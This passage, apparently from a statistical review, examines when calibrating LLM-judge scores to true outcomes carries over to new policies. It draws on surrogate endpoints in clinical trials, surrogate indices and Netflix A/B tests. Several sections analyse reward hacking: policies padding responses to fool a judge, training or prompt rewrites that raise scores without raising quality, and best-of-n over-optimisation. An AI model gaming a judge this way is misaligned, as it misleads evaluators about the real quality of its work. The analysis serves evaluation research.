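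The paper's appendix includes the missing condition, Y ⊥ A | (X, S), among the assumptions sufficient for transport. This condition is a version of Prentice's criterion for surrogate outcomes in medicine. With it added, the rule holds for a new policy with the same judge and raters.

In the four-node diagram, the score adds no information about the outcome once the response is known, so E[Y | x, a, s] equals E[Y | x, a]. Sufficiency therefore requires all responses to a prompt that can receive a given score to have the same expected outcome. Even a judge that makes only random errors violates this condition, because good and bad responses can then receive the same score, and a policy that produces good responses at a different rate changes the proportion of good responses at a given score.

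How large is the error when the score is not sufficient? Let W be the number of times as often the new policy produces a response as the old one did. Let m(S, X) be the average of W among the old policy's responses with the same score and prompt, and let Δ be a response's expected outcome minus f(S, X). If the old policy could have produced every response that the new one does, then

E_target[Y − f(S, X)] = E_source[(W − m(S, X)) Δ]

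To derive this, we reweight the source responses by W, which turns the left side into E_source[W Δ]. We then subtract E_source[m(S, X) Δ], which is zero because Δ averages zero at every combination of score and prompt. Landesberg and Narayan use an inequality of this form to bound the error by the product of the typical sizes of W − m and Δ.

The equation shows two ways a calibration can carry over to a new policy. If the score is sufficient, Δ is zero for every response. If W equals m, the new policy favours some responses over others only according to their scores, and f remains correct even if the score is not sufficient.

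### A judge that rewards padding

Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and the judge passes any response that is good or padded with impressive filler. In the source, 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones are padded. The judge therefore passes all the good responses and 10% of the bad ones, which is 55% of all responses. Of those that pass, a fraction 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.909, are good, and none that fail are good, so f(pass) = 0.909 and f(fail) = 0.

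A new policy is just as good but pads 60% of its responses. The pass rate rises to 80%, and f predicts a mean outcome of 0.8 × 0.909 = 0.727, but the true mean is still 0.5. In terms of the equation, the new policy produces bad padded responses six times as often as the old one, but passing responses only about 1.5 times as often.

Now suppose the evaluator records padding as a covariate. Unpadded responses that pass are all good, so their value is 1. The judge passes every padded response, and half of these are good in the source, so their value is 0.5. The estimate for the new policy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct.

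The covariate works here because only padding has changed. If the share of good responses also falls to 0.3, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.42, which is 0.12 too high.

| Policy | Share good | Share padded | Pass rate | Estimate from f(S) | Estimate with padding added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More padding | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.727 | 0.5 |
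| More padding, fewer good | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.655 | 0.42 |

We can see why by splitting the response into two nodes, quality and padding. If only padding changes, the path is E → padding → S ← quality → Y. Conditioning on the score opens this path at S, but also conditioning on padding blocks it. If quality changes, the path is E → quality → Y, and conditioning on padding doesn't block it because padding isn't on that path. Among unpadded responses, the score still corrects for the change because a pass identifies the quality exactly. Among padded responses, the score gives no information about quality, so f predicts the source's share of 0.5 when the true share is 0.3.

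A covariate such as response length therefore protects against changes in length, but not against a drop in quality that the judge's scores don't reflect. Sufficiency, if it held, would protect against both. An evaluator who adds covariates one by one is trying to approach sufficiency, but the example doesn't show how to tell when to stop. The function that produced the estimate of 0.42 had just been applied to a different policy without error.

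Some features that affect whether a calibration carries over are hard to identify in advance. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge its own solutions to MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. The calibrated scores overstated the results by 0.065 on average, which they attribute to the model's preference for its own output. Whatever feature of these solutions raises the judge's scores has the same effect as padding, but an evaluator would struggle to measure it.

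### Picking the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection draws n responses to a prompt from one policy, has a judge score each, and returns the highest-scoring one. The judge is often a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that best-of-n uses the reward model only to rerank responses, not to train the policy.

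Selection changes the policy, since users now see different responses, but it leaves the calibration f(S, X) intact. This holds even when the score is not sufficient, and even though selection favors high scores, some of which are mistakes.

To see why, fix a prompt x and suppose that no two responses tie. Let F(s) be the probability that a single response to x scores below s. A response a with score s comes out on top if it is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. The probability that the procedure returns it is therefore

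n F(s)^(n−1) P(a, s | x)

The factor in front of P(a, s | x) depends on the score but not on anything else about the response. When we look only at returned responses with score s, the factor is the same for all of them and cancels:

P(a | s, x, returned) = P(a | s, x)

At each score, the mix of responses and the average outcome are the same as before. Breaking ties at random gives the same result, since it treats tied responses alike. This is the W = m case of the error equation.

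Suppose we use the padding judge and every prompt has the same mix of responses as the source. A single response passes with probability 0.55. The best of eight passes with probability 0.998, since it fails only if all eight fail. Among the responses that pass, 90.9% are still good, so the calibration correctly predicts a mean outcome of 0.907.

The result holds only within a prompt, so f(S) can still fail across prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. A single response passes 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones. Passing responses are always good on easy prompts but good only half the time on hard ones, and failing responses are always bad. Most passes come from easy prompts, so f(pass) is 0.95. Choosing the best of eight responses raises the pass rate on hard prompts to 57%, so a larger share of passes comes from hard prompts. f(S) then predicts that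 75% of the chosen responses are good, but only 64% are. Estimating f(pass) separately for easy and hard prompts gives the correct figure.

The score given to f must also be the one used to select the response. If an evaluator rescores the winner with a judge whose errors are random, the new score leaves out some of the information used in selection. Winners will then usually be better than ordinary responses with the same new score, and f will underestimate them. If a second judge shares some of the first one's weaknesses, f can overestimate them instead.

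A calibration that holds under selection can still predict that selection makes things worse. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the responses to each prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average outcome at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Q is essentially f(S, X) with ranks in place of scores, averaged over prompts. The mean outcome under best-of-n is

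V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Q does not depend on n. Only the weights n u^(n−1) do, and they move towards the top ranks as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot have more peaks and troughs than Q. If Q never falls, a larger n never lowers the mean outcome, and if the mean outcome does fall, Q must turn down somewhere.

Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, so it can't follow a drop in outcomes at the highest scores. If the judge gives its highest scores to poor responses, isotonic regression pools them with the good responses scored just below and predicts the same outcome for both. The estimated mean outcome then levels off as n grows, while the true mean declines. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage method that can follow the decline because it starts by fitting a flexible curve to the scores.

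Labels are also scarce for the high-scoring responses that a large n tends to return. When n is 64, about 47% of the returned responses come from the top 1% of scores for their prompt, but a random sample of 300 single responses contains only about three from that top 1%. For an outcome between 0 and 1, a fault in the top 0.1% of ranks can change the mean by at most 0.01 when n is 10, but by up to 0.63 when n is 1,000. An evaluator who plans to use a large n should therefore label many high-scoring responses, because f may be badly estimated there even if it is valid.

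Whether Q starts to fall depends on the judge's largest errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a judge whose score is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, higher scores always mean better responses on average. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are more common, the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors, and the average quality of those responses falls back to that of an ordinary response. If the errors are instead largest for bad responses, selecting by score can be worse than picking at random, even with normal errors.

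Tail failures seem to be uncommon in practice at moderate n. Gui and colleagues found few of them in a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four policies on five tasks, and all of them were in code generation. With only 32 responses per prompt, the collection can't show what happens at a larger n, such as 1,000.

They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no curve had a statistically supported downturn. One clear failure occurred on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers. The share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct less often than average without the question, but more often than average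 with it.

In the selection diagram, removing the question counts as changing the judge, even though the reward model and the answers stayed the same. The missing information does not fully explain the failure, because the failure disappeared when Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept its place in the input. A seemingly trivial change of format can therefore invalidate a calibration.

### Training against the score

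Training a policy to get higher scores can raise them as much as selection does but affect the outcome very differently. Suppose a developer trains a model against the padding judge, and the model learns to pad everything while its quality stays the same. All its responses pass, so f predicts a mean outcome of 0.909, but only half of them are good.

Best-of-eight sampling from the untrained model has a pass rate of 99.8%, against 100% for the trained model, with the same prompts, judge and raters. But the true mean outcome is 0.907 for best-of-eight and 0.5 for the trained model. Best-of-eight selects responses only by the judge's verdict, so the responses that pass keep the untrained model's mix of good responses and padding, while training changed that mix.

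Training doesn't have to change E[Y | S, X], the expected outcome given the score and the prompt. Developers commonly penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of responses. If the judge always gives the same response the same score, the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(S/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales within each prompt. Because the multiplier depends only on the score and the prompt, an ideally trained policy would preserve E[Y | S, X], just as selection does.

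In real training, two responses with the same score can gain very different amounts of probability, so that W no longer equals m. This happens because training adjusts parameters that affect many responses at once, and a habit such as padding may be easier to learn than correct answers to hard questions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that training can make responses common that the original model would almost never have produced. Best-of-n returns only responses that the original policy sampled. The source contains no outcome labels for the new kinds of response, so f is an extrapolation for them even if their scores are in a familiar range.

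Developers can also optimise against a score by repeatedly rewriting a model's instructions, without changing its parameters. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt led a model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at finding defects did not improve. The system's own engineer described this case, but it closely resembles the padding example. Revising prompts carries the same risk as training because a new instruction can change responses in ways that the score does not capture.

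In a related example from medicine, Pearl and Bareinboim point out that once cholesterol proves to be a good predictor of heart disease, drug manufacturers rush to offer substances that lower it. The relation between cholesterol and disease in the original trial may not hold for a drug chosen because it lowers cholesterol.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the outcome stalls or falls. Researchers usually measure the outcome with a "gold" reward model, which is larger or trained separately, because human labels would cost too much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces the best-known figure, from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues. The figure plots the optimised reward model's score against that of a held-out reference model, and the gap between them represents the degree of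 over-optimisation.

That gap is different from the residual Y − f(S, X). With the padding judge, a single response has a pass rate of 0.55 and a mean outcome of 0.5, a gap of 0.05. Best-of-eight widens the gap to 0.09, but the calibration remains exact. A growing gap shows that the raw score is becoming more misleading, which f is meant to correct. To test whether f has failed, a researcher must compare outcomes at equal scores before and after optimisation.

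Recent best-of-n experiments fit this account. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so researchers often report KL instead of n. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, tested several reward models on 300 prompts unlike those in their training data. Gold scores for several existing methods levelled off or declined once KL exceeded 2 (n of about 19) when the responses came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Since best-of-n leaves f(S, X) intact, these declines mean that score already predicted gold score poorly among the top few per cent of ordinary responses. Enough gold labels on those responses would have revealed the problem before selection.

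*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, including one of the standard type, using best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts with n up to 405 (a KL of about 5). All three models gave steadily higher scores as n grew. The standard model gave the highest scores, but the responses it selected had the lowest gold scores. Comparing raw scores from different judges therefore doesn't show which judge selects better responses, and each judge needs its own calibration.

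KL is sometimes used as a safety limit, on the reasoning that a policy close to the original cannot have gone far wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n already keeps KL low unless n grows exponentially, and suggests this may be partly why one method of further regularisation brought little improvement. For calibration, how the policy changes matters more than how far it moves. In the padding example, the policy that pads 60% of its responses has a KL of only about 0.75 from the source, yet f is wrong by 0.227. Under the same judge, best-of-eight has a KL of about 0.6, and f is exact.

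## Surrogate outcomes in clinical trials and online experiments

A new drug raises the same problem as a new policy in an AI evaluation. The outcome Y, often death, can take years to observe. Medical researchers therefore measure something earlier, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and infer the drug's effect on Y from its effect on that measurement. This measurement, called a surrogate, corresponds to the score S. Researchers have eventually observed Y for many treatments, so medicine has a long record of which surrogates carried over to new treatments and which did not.

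### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement S is a surrogate for an outcome Y only if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on S is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on Y. This definition is stricter than the one some researchers used in the 1980s, which required only that S correlate well enough with Y.

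To turn this definition into something researchers can check, Prentice requires that

Y ⊥ T | S

where T is the treatment. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. (Prentice states this for the death rate at each moment, given the history of the surrogate up to then.) S must also predict Y, and the treatment's effects on S must not cancel out in their effect on Y. Sufficiency of the score is the same idea with responses in place of treatments.

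Testing the criterion requires comparing patients who have the same surrogate value but received different treatments, so data from a single treatment are not enough. A high correlation between S and Y among patients given the same treatment does not imply the criterion, because it only shows how Y varies with S under that treatment.

The criterion is hard to meet even when the surrogate is close to the outcome. Prentice considers trials of breast cancer screening that count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Women without such a diagnosis must have the same death rate whether or not they were screened, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Women with the diagnosis must also have the same death rate in both groups, which requires a narrow definition, because screening may otherwise catch the milder of these cancers earlier and improve survival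 after diagnosis.

Prentice also points out that whether S is a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history may be a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes aimed at preventing the disease, but not when comparing preventive drugs.

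### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with ventricular arrhythmia, which starts in the heart's lower chambers, have almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes how three drugs suppressed these arrhythmias and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for the most severe cases. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

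The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing arrhythmia, the surrogate outcome, reduces deaths. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and admitted only patients whose arrhythmia the drugs could suppress. In the first part of the trial, 432 patients took encainide, 323 took flecainide and 743 took a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of those on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). More patients died on the drugs even though the drugs could suppress their arrhythmia. The investigators stopped both drugs early. They continued the trial with the third drug, moricizine, and later found that it too increased the risk of death.

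A calibration function learned from untreated patients would have predicted the opposite, because those with fewer arrhythmias live longer. The trial shows that the relation changed under treatment but not why. The drugs may have harmed the heart in a way that the count of extra beats does not capture. Arrhythmias may also be partly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would leave the damage in place. Fleming and DeMets write that even in retrospect they can only speculate about the causes of such failures.

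The same surrogate can fail for one set of treatments and succeed for another, as cholesterol did. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials in which diets, hormones and various drugs lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. Fleming and DeMets chose most of their cases to illustrate failure, so their list doesn't show how often surrogates fail.

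### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) identifies three ways this can happen. The treatment may have an effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect. Another factor, such as general health, may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and worsen it in others whose outcomes depend more on it.

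Confounding by general health can produce the paradox even if the treatment works only through the surrogate. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail. Without treatment, a blood marker is high in 80% of the robust and 20% of the frail. With a low marker, 90% of robust and 50% of frail patients survive. A high marker lowers each patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

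| Untreated patients | Share who are robust | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| High marker | 80% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72% |
| Low marker | 20% | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58% |

Patients with a high marker survive more often than the others because most of them are robust, so the marker looks beneficial. Overall, 65% of untreated patients survive. If a drug raises the marker in everyone, the calibration function predicts that survival will rise to 72%, but survival actually falls to 60% because half of the patients with a high marker are now frail.

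In the causal graph, the marker is a collider on the path drug → marker ← health → survival, so conditioning on it opens the path. If the researchers also record frailty and use it as a covariate, the prediction is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%, which is correct. Recording more consequences of the drug would help only to the extent that they indicate the patients' health.

Calibration is less threatened when effects fall on different people. Suppose survival depends only on a marker and is 40% at a value of 0, 80% at 2 and 90% at 10. Every patient starts at 2, and a drug moves half of them to 10 and half to 0. The average marker rises from 2 to 5, but survival falls from 80% to 65%. A researcher who compares average markers would get the direction of the drug's effect wrong. Using f to convert each patient's marker to a survival probability before averaging would give exactly 65%, because Prentice's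 criterion holds. f fails only if the patients the drug helps and those it harms also differ in survival at the same marker value.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, under each treatment, higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes. Second, for any threshold, the share of patients whose surrogate exceeds it must be at least as large with treatment as without. Third, at each surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The drug that moves patients to 0 or 10 violates the second condition. The drug that raises everyone's marker violates the third, because among patients with a high marker, 60% of treated patients survive, compared with 72% of untreated ones.

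The requirement at equal surrogate values is weaker than Prentice's criterion because it allows a treatment to have benefits that the surrogate doesn't capture. Together, the three conditions guarantee the direction of the effect but not its size. A researcher still can't check the requirement at equal surrogate values until she has outcomes for the new treatment.

### Validation across many trials

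Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues proposed a different standard, which asks whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To answer this, researchers collect many past trials that measured both. For each trial i, they estimate the effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and the effect on the outcome, βᵢ, and fit a line through the resulting points:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + error

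They then leave out one trial, fit the line to the others and use it to predict the left-out trial's βᵢ from its αᵢ. If the line is β = −1 + 0.5α, for example, a drug that shrinks tumours in an extra 12% of patients should raise survival by 5 percentage points. Repeating the prediction for each trial shows how large the errors are likely to be for a new trial of the same sort.

Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, report this trial-level association separately from the individual-level association, which describes how closely S and Y agree within patients. A surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and a weak trial-level one. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how this can happen in cancer treatment. Suppose every ten-point rise in the share of patients whose tumours shrink adds 3 points to survival,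 but the stronger drugs that produce the rise also cause enough deaths from toxicity to lower survival by 3 points. Survival then doesn't improve from one drug to the next, although patients whose tumours shrink still live longer than patients whose tumours don't.

If toxicity instead lowers the outcome by 1 point whatever the drug's strength, Prentice's criterion still fails, but the line remains accurate because the intercept γ₀ absorbs the constant loss. The trial-level approach therefore works despite direct effects, as long as they follow the same pattern in every trial.

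The main difficulty is that the sample size is the number of trials, not the number of patients. Molenberghs and colleagues use the example of a meta-analysis of five schizophrenia drug trials, which gives only five data points if each trial counts as one.

Online platforms have far more trials to work with. The largest run more than 10,000 A/B tests a year, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Most A/B tests last no more than a few weeks, but platforms care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities concluded at a workshop on this problem.

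Regressing estimated long-term effects on estimated short-term effects across experiments can show a relation that doesn't exist between the true effects. Suppose a change to a website has no effect, but by chance the users who see it are slightly more active than the others. Their activity will be higher both in the first week and six months later. Over many such tests, the estimated short-term and long-term effects will be strongly correlated even though every true effect is zero. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random and estimate the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, which makes the chance errors independent. Larger experiments also reduce the bias.

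### The surrogate index

Many researchers have only one new trial, which is too recent to have long-term outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (*The Surrogate Index*, 2019) combine such a trial with an older dataset that contains the surrogates and the outcome but need not record any treatment. They use the older data to estimate the expected outcome given several short-term measurements and covariates. This estimate, called the surrogate index, is a calibration function f(S, X), where S is the list of short-term measurements and X is the covariates. The estimated long-term effect is the average of f among treated people in the new trial minus its average among the controls.

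Besides random assignment, or an adequate adjustment for its absence, the method requires two assumptions. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion given the covariates, applied within the new trial. Comparability means that the outcome has the same distribution given S and X in both datasets. Together they allow f to stand in for the missing outcomes:

E[Y | S, X, T, new trial] = E[Y | S, X, new trial] = E[Y | S, X, older data] = f(S, X)

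The first equality uses surrogacy and the second uses comparability. In a selection diagram where E marks the difference between the datasets, comparability holds if S and X block every path from E to Y. The older data must also contain people with every combination of S and X found in the new trial.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions have no testable implications for the two datasets alone, because neither dataset includes both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers can test surrogacy only if they observe the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome for the same people.

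Using several surrogates can make the assumptions more plausible. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If the older advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest, so the old relation predicts too many purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error, because visitors attracted by clickbait tend to leave sooner.

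Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme at four sites and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the new trial and hid its long-term outcomes. They learned f from the other three sites, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, after removing the data on who had joined the programme. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to recover the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

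The standard error is smaller because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the surrogates don't predict. This standard error covers only statistical error, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrow intervals don't account for bias from confounding. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) notes that surrogates can also be used only to improve precision.

The GAIN result is good evidence that f can carry over from one place to another. It is much weaker evidence that f carries over to new treatments, because the data from the other three sites included people who had been through the same programme. f therefore already partly reflected anything unusual in how GAIN changed the relation between early and later employment. A reanalysis in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) suggests that the choice of surrogates also matters. Its index came closer to the true long-term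 effect when it used 32 quarters instead of 16, and when it included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment.

The standard method did worse on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) split data from one randomised evaluation to guarantee comparability, but the standard index substantially underestimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment in the fourth year. Participants earned less at first because they were in training. In the wider population, low early earnings often indicate lower ability and poor prospects, so the index predicted later outcomes that were too low for participants. The confounding hid a benefit here, rather than a harm as in the blood marker example.

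### Two hundred tests at Netflix

The largest published check of a surrogate index on past treatments comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. It uses 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 versions (test arms) with the existing ones.

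Their index used only early values of the outcome itself. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a user's daily average over 63 days from the values on each of the first 14 days. They fitted one version to data from the same users before the test began, and another to data from users in a similar test. They counted an arm as worth launching if its estimated effect was positive and statistically significant.

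The index and the full 63 days led to the same launch decision in about 95% of cases. Of the arms that the index would have launched, 79% also passed on the full data. Of the arms that passed on the full data, the index found 65%. These three percentages imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 arms:

| | 63 days: launch | 63 days: don't launch |
|---|---|---|
| Index: launch | 62 | 17 |
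| Index: don't launch | 34 | 887 |

Only about one arm in ten was worth launching on the full data, so a rule of never launching anything would also have agreed about 90% of the time. The 79% and 65% are therefore more informative than the 95%. (The 95% can't describe agreement on statistical significance. About 79% of the direct estimates and 86.5% of the index's estimates were not significant, so the two must have differed in at least 7.5% of arms.)

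Most of the index's errors were missed improvements. It would never have launched an arm with a significantly negative effect at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the missed improvements, and two-week tests free enough capacity for that. The calculation assumes that the additional tests would be as promising as the existing ones and that their benefits add up.

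The comparison favours the index in some respects. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, so the two estimates share data and some of their random error. Sixty-three days is also short compared with the years over which a drug may do harm. The average difference between the index's estimates and the direct ones was close to zero, but large differences were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A company that averages its results over hundreds of tests can accept a few large errors more easily than someone judging a single treatment.

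### From past treatments to a new kind

Suppose a surrogate has predicted the outcome correctly for ten treatments in a row. If the next treatment is like a random draw from the same pool, this is useful but limited evidence, because a surrogate that fails for 26% of treatments would still predict ten in a row correctly about 5% of the time. If the next treatment comes from a different pool, the ten successes put no limit on the surrogate's chance of failure.

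Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most of the experts agreed that surrogate indices work well only within a class of experiments. For example, an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for a change to a ranking algorithm. At least one participant thought that broader measures could apply across classes. Sigerson and colleagues reconcile the two views by asking whether treatments work through the same mechanisms, which may not be clear from how similar the treatments look. A company might find that users who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every seventh day. The notifications would raise 7-day activity without creating the interest that used to lie behind it.

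The experts thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, but that this is more common for certain types of change, such as changes to how a platform measures content quality. Facebook stopped using several quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. This reversal could not have been predicted from ordinary changes, even if short-term and long-term effects had usually agreed in those.

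Past experiments also tend to leave out the treatments that would test a surrogate hardest. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect looks very bad or very good, so the long experiments have moderate effects. If researchers fit a line to these experiments, they are extrapolating when they apply it to a treatment with a much larger effect on the surrogate.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers assessed a new short-term metric on 123 past tests. They chose tests similar to the future ones that the metric would inform, which makes the evidence more relevant to those future tests but limits the claim to tests of that kind.

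An evaluator of AI systems who has outcome labels for several policies can follow the same procedure. She leaves out one policy, fits f to the rest, compares the left-out policy's predicted mean outcome with its true mean, and repeats this for each policy. If all the policies are one model with different instructions, small errors support using f for another set of instructions written in the same way. Small errors are only weak evidence that f works for a model trained to score well with the judge, because none of the policies she left out was trained that way.

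## Changes in the base rate and the direction of calibration

If a new policy is better or worse than the earlier ones, the base rate (the share of cases with the positive outcome) differs between source and target. That alone can make a calibration function wrong, even if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. In the simplest case, the outcome is good or bad and the score is pass or fail.

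### Two relations that might be stable

An evaluator who reuses f assumes that P(Y | S) is stable, meaning that the share of good responses among those that pass, and among those that fail, is the same in both environments. She could instead assume that P(S | Y) is stable, so that the judge's sensitivity (the share of good responses that pass) and specificity (the share of bad responses that fail) do not change.

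Each assumption has its own selection diagram:

- P(Y | S) is stable: E → S → Y
- P(S | Y) is stable: E → Y → S

In the first diagram, conditioning on the score blocks the path from E to the outcome. In the second, conditioning on the outcome blocks the path from E to the score. Machine learning researchers call the first situation covariate shift and the second label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) explains the difference with pneumonia. During an outbreak, the disease causes the same symptoms as before, so P(symptoms | disease) is stable, but a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia.

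The score and the expert's verdict are both effects of the response, so neither diagram describes a judge exactly. But suppose that the score and verdict depend only on the response's quality, and that the new policy changes only how often the quality is good. If the experts always identify quality correctly and the judge makes random errors, Y is equivalent to quality and the second diagram applies. If the judge always identifies quality correctly and the experts make random errors, the first diagram applies.

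Bayes' rule shows how the two relations are connected:

odds of good at score s = [P(s | good) / P(s | bad)] × overall odds of good

The fraction in brackets depends only on P(S | Y). If it stays the same while the base rate changes, the odds at every score change by the same factor, so P(Y | S) changes. P(S | Y) and P(Y | S) can both stay the same when the base rate changes only if the judge never gives a good response and a bad response the same score, which would mean it separates them perfectly.

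Suppose a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, and half of the source responses are good. Of every 100 responses, 45 good and 10 bad ones pass, while 5 good and 40 bad ones fail. So f(pass) = 45/55 = 0.818 and f(fail) = 5/45 = 0.111.

In the target, only 20% of responses are good, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same, so 18 good and 16 bad responses in every 100 pass. A response that passes therefore has a 53% chance of being good, not 82% as in the calibration data. The calibrated estimate of the share of good responses is 0.34 × 0.818 + 0.66 × 0.111 = 0.35, although the true share is 0.2.

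The estimate fell by only about half as much as the base rate did. When P(S | Y) is stable, the ratio of the change in the estimate to the change in the base rate equals the squared correlation between f(S) and Y in the source, which is 0.49 here. With a weak judge this correlation is low, so the estimate stays close to the source's base rate whatever the target's base rate is.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

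If P(S | Y) is stable, the evaluator can work backwards from the target's pass rate p to its base rate b. The responses that pass are the good ones that the judge accepts and the bad ones that it accepts by mistake:

p = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and compare it with four other estimators. Each estimator assumes that something different is stable, and they give these results in the example:

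| Estimator | What it assumes | Estimate (truth 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Target's raw pass rate | The pass rate equals the base rate | 0.34 |
| Average of the source labels | The base rate is stable | 0.50 |
| Pass rate plus the source average of Y − S | The average of Y − S is stable | 0.29 |
| Calibration function | P(Y \| S) is stable | 0.35 |
| Rogan-Gladen | P(S \| Y) is stable | 0.20 |

The correction does better here because the example keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed. Lee and colleagues also keep them fixed when they simulate a changed base rate, so their simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real judges behave this way. They justify the assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge with the same instructions throughout, but acknowledge that response length, response style or prompt type could change the judge's errors.

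The confidence interval has to reflect three sources of sampling error, because the evaluator estimates the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. With n unlabelled target responses, and with m₁ good and m₀ bad responses among the labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

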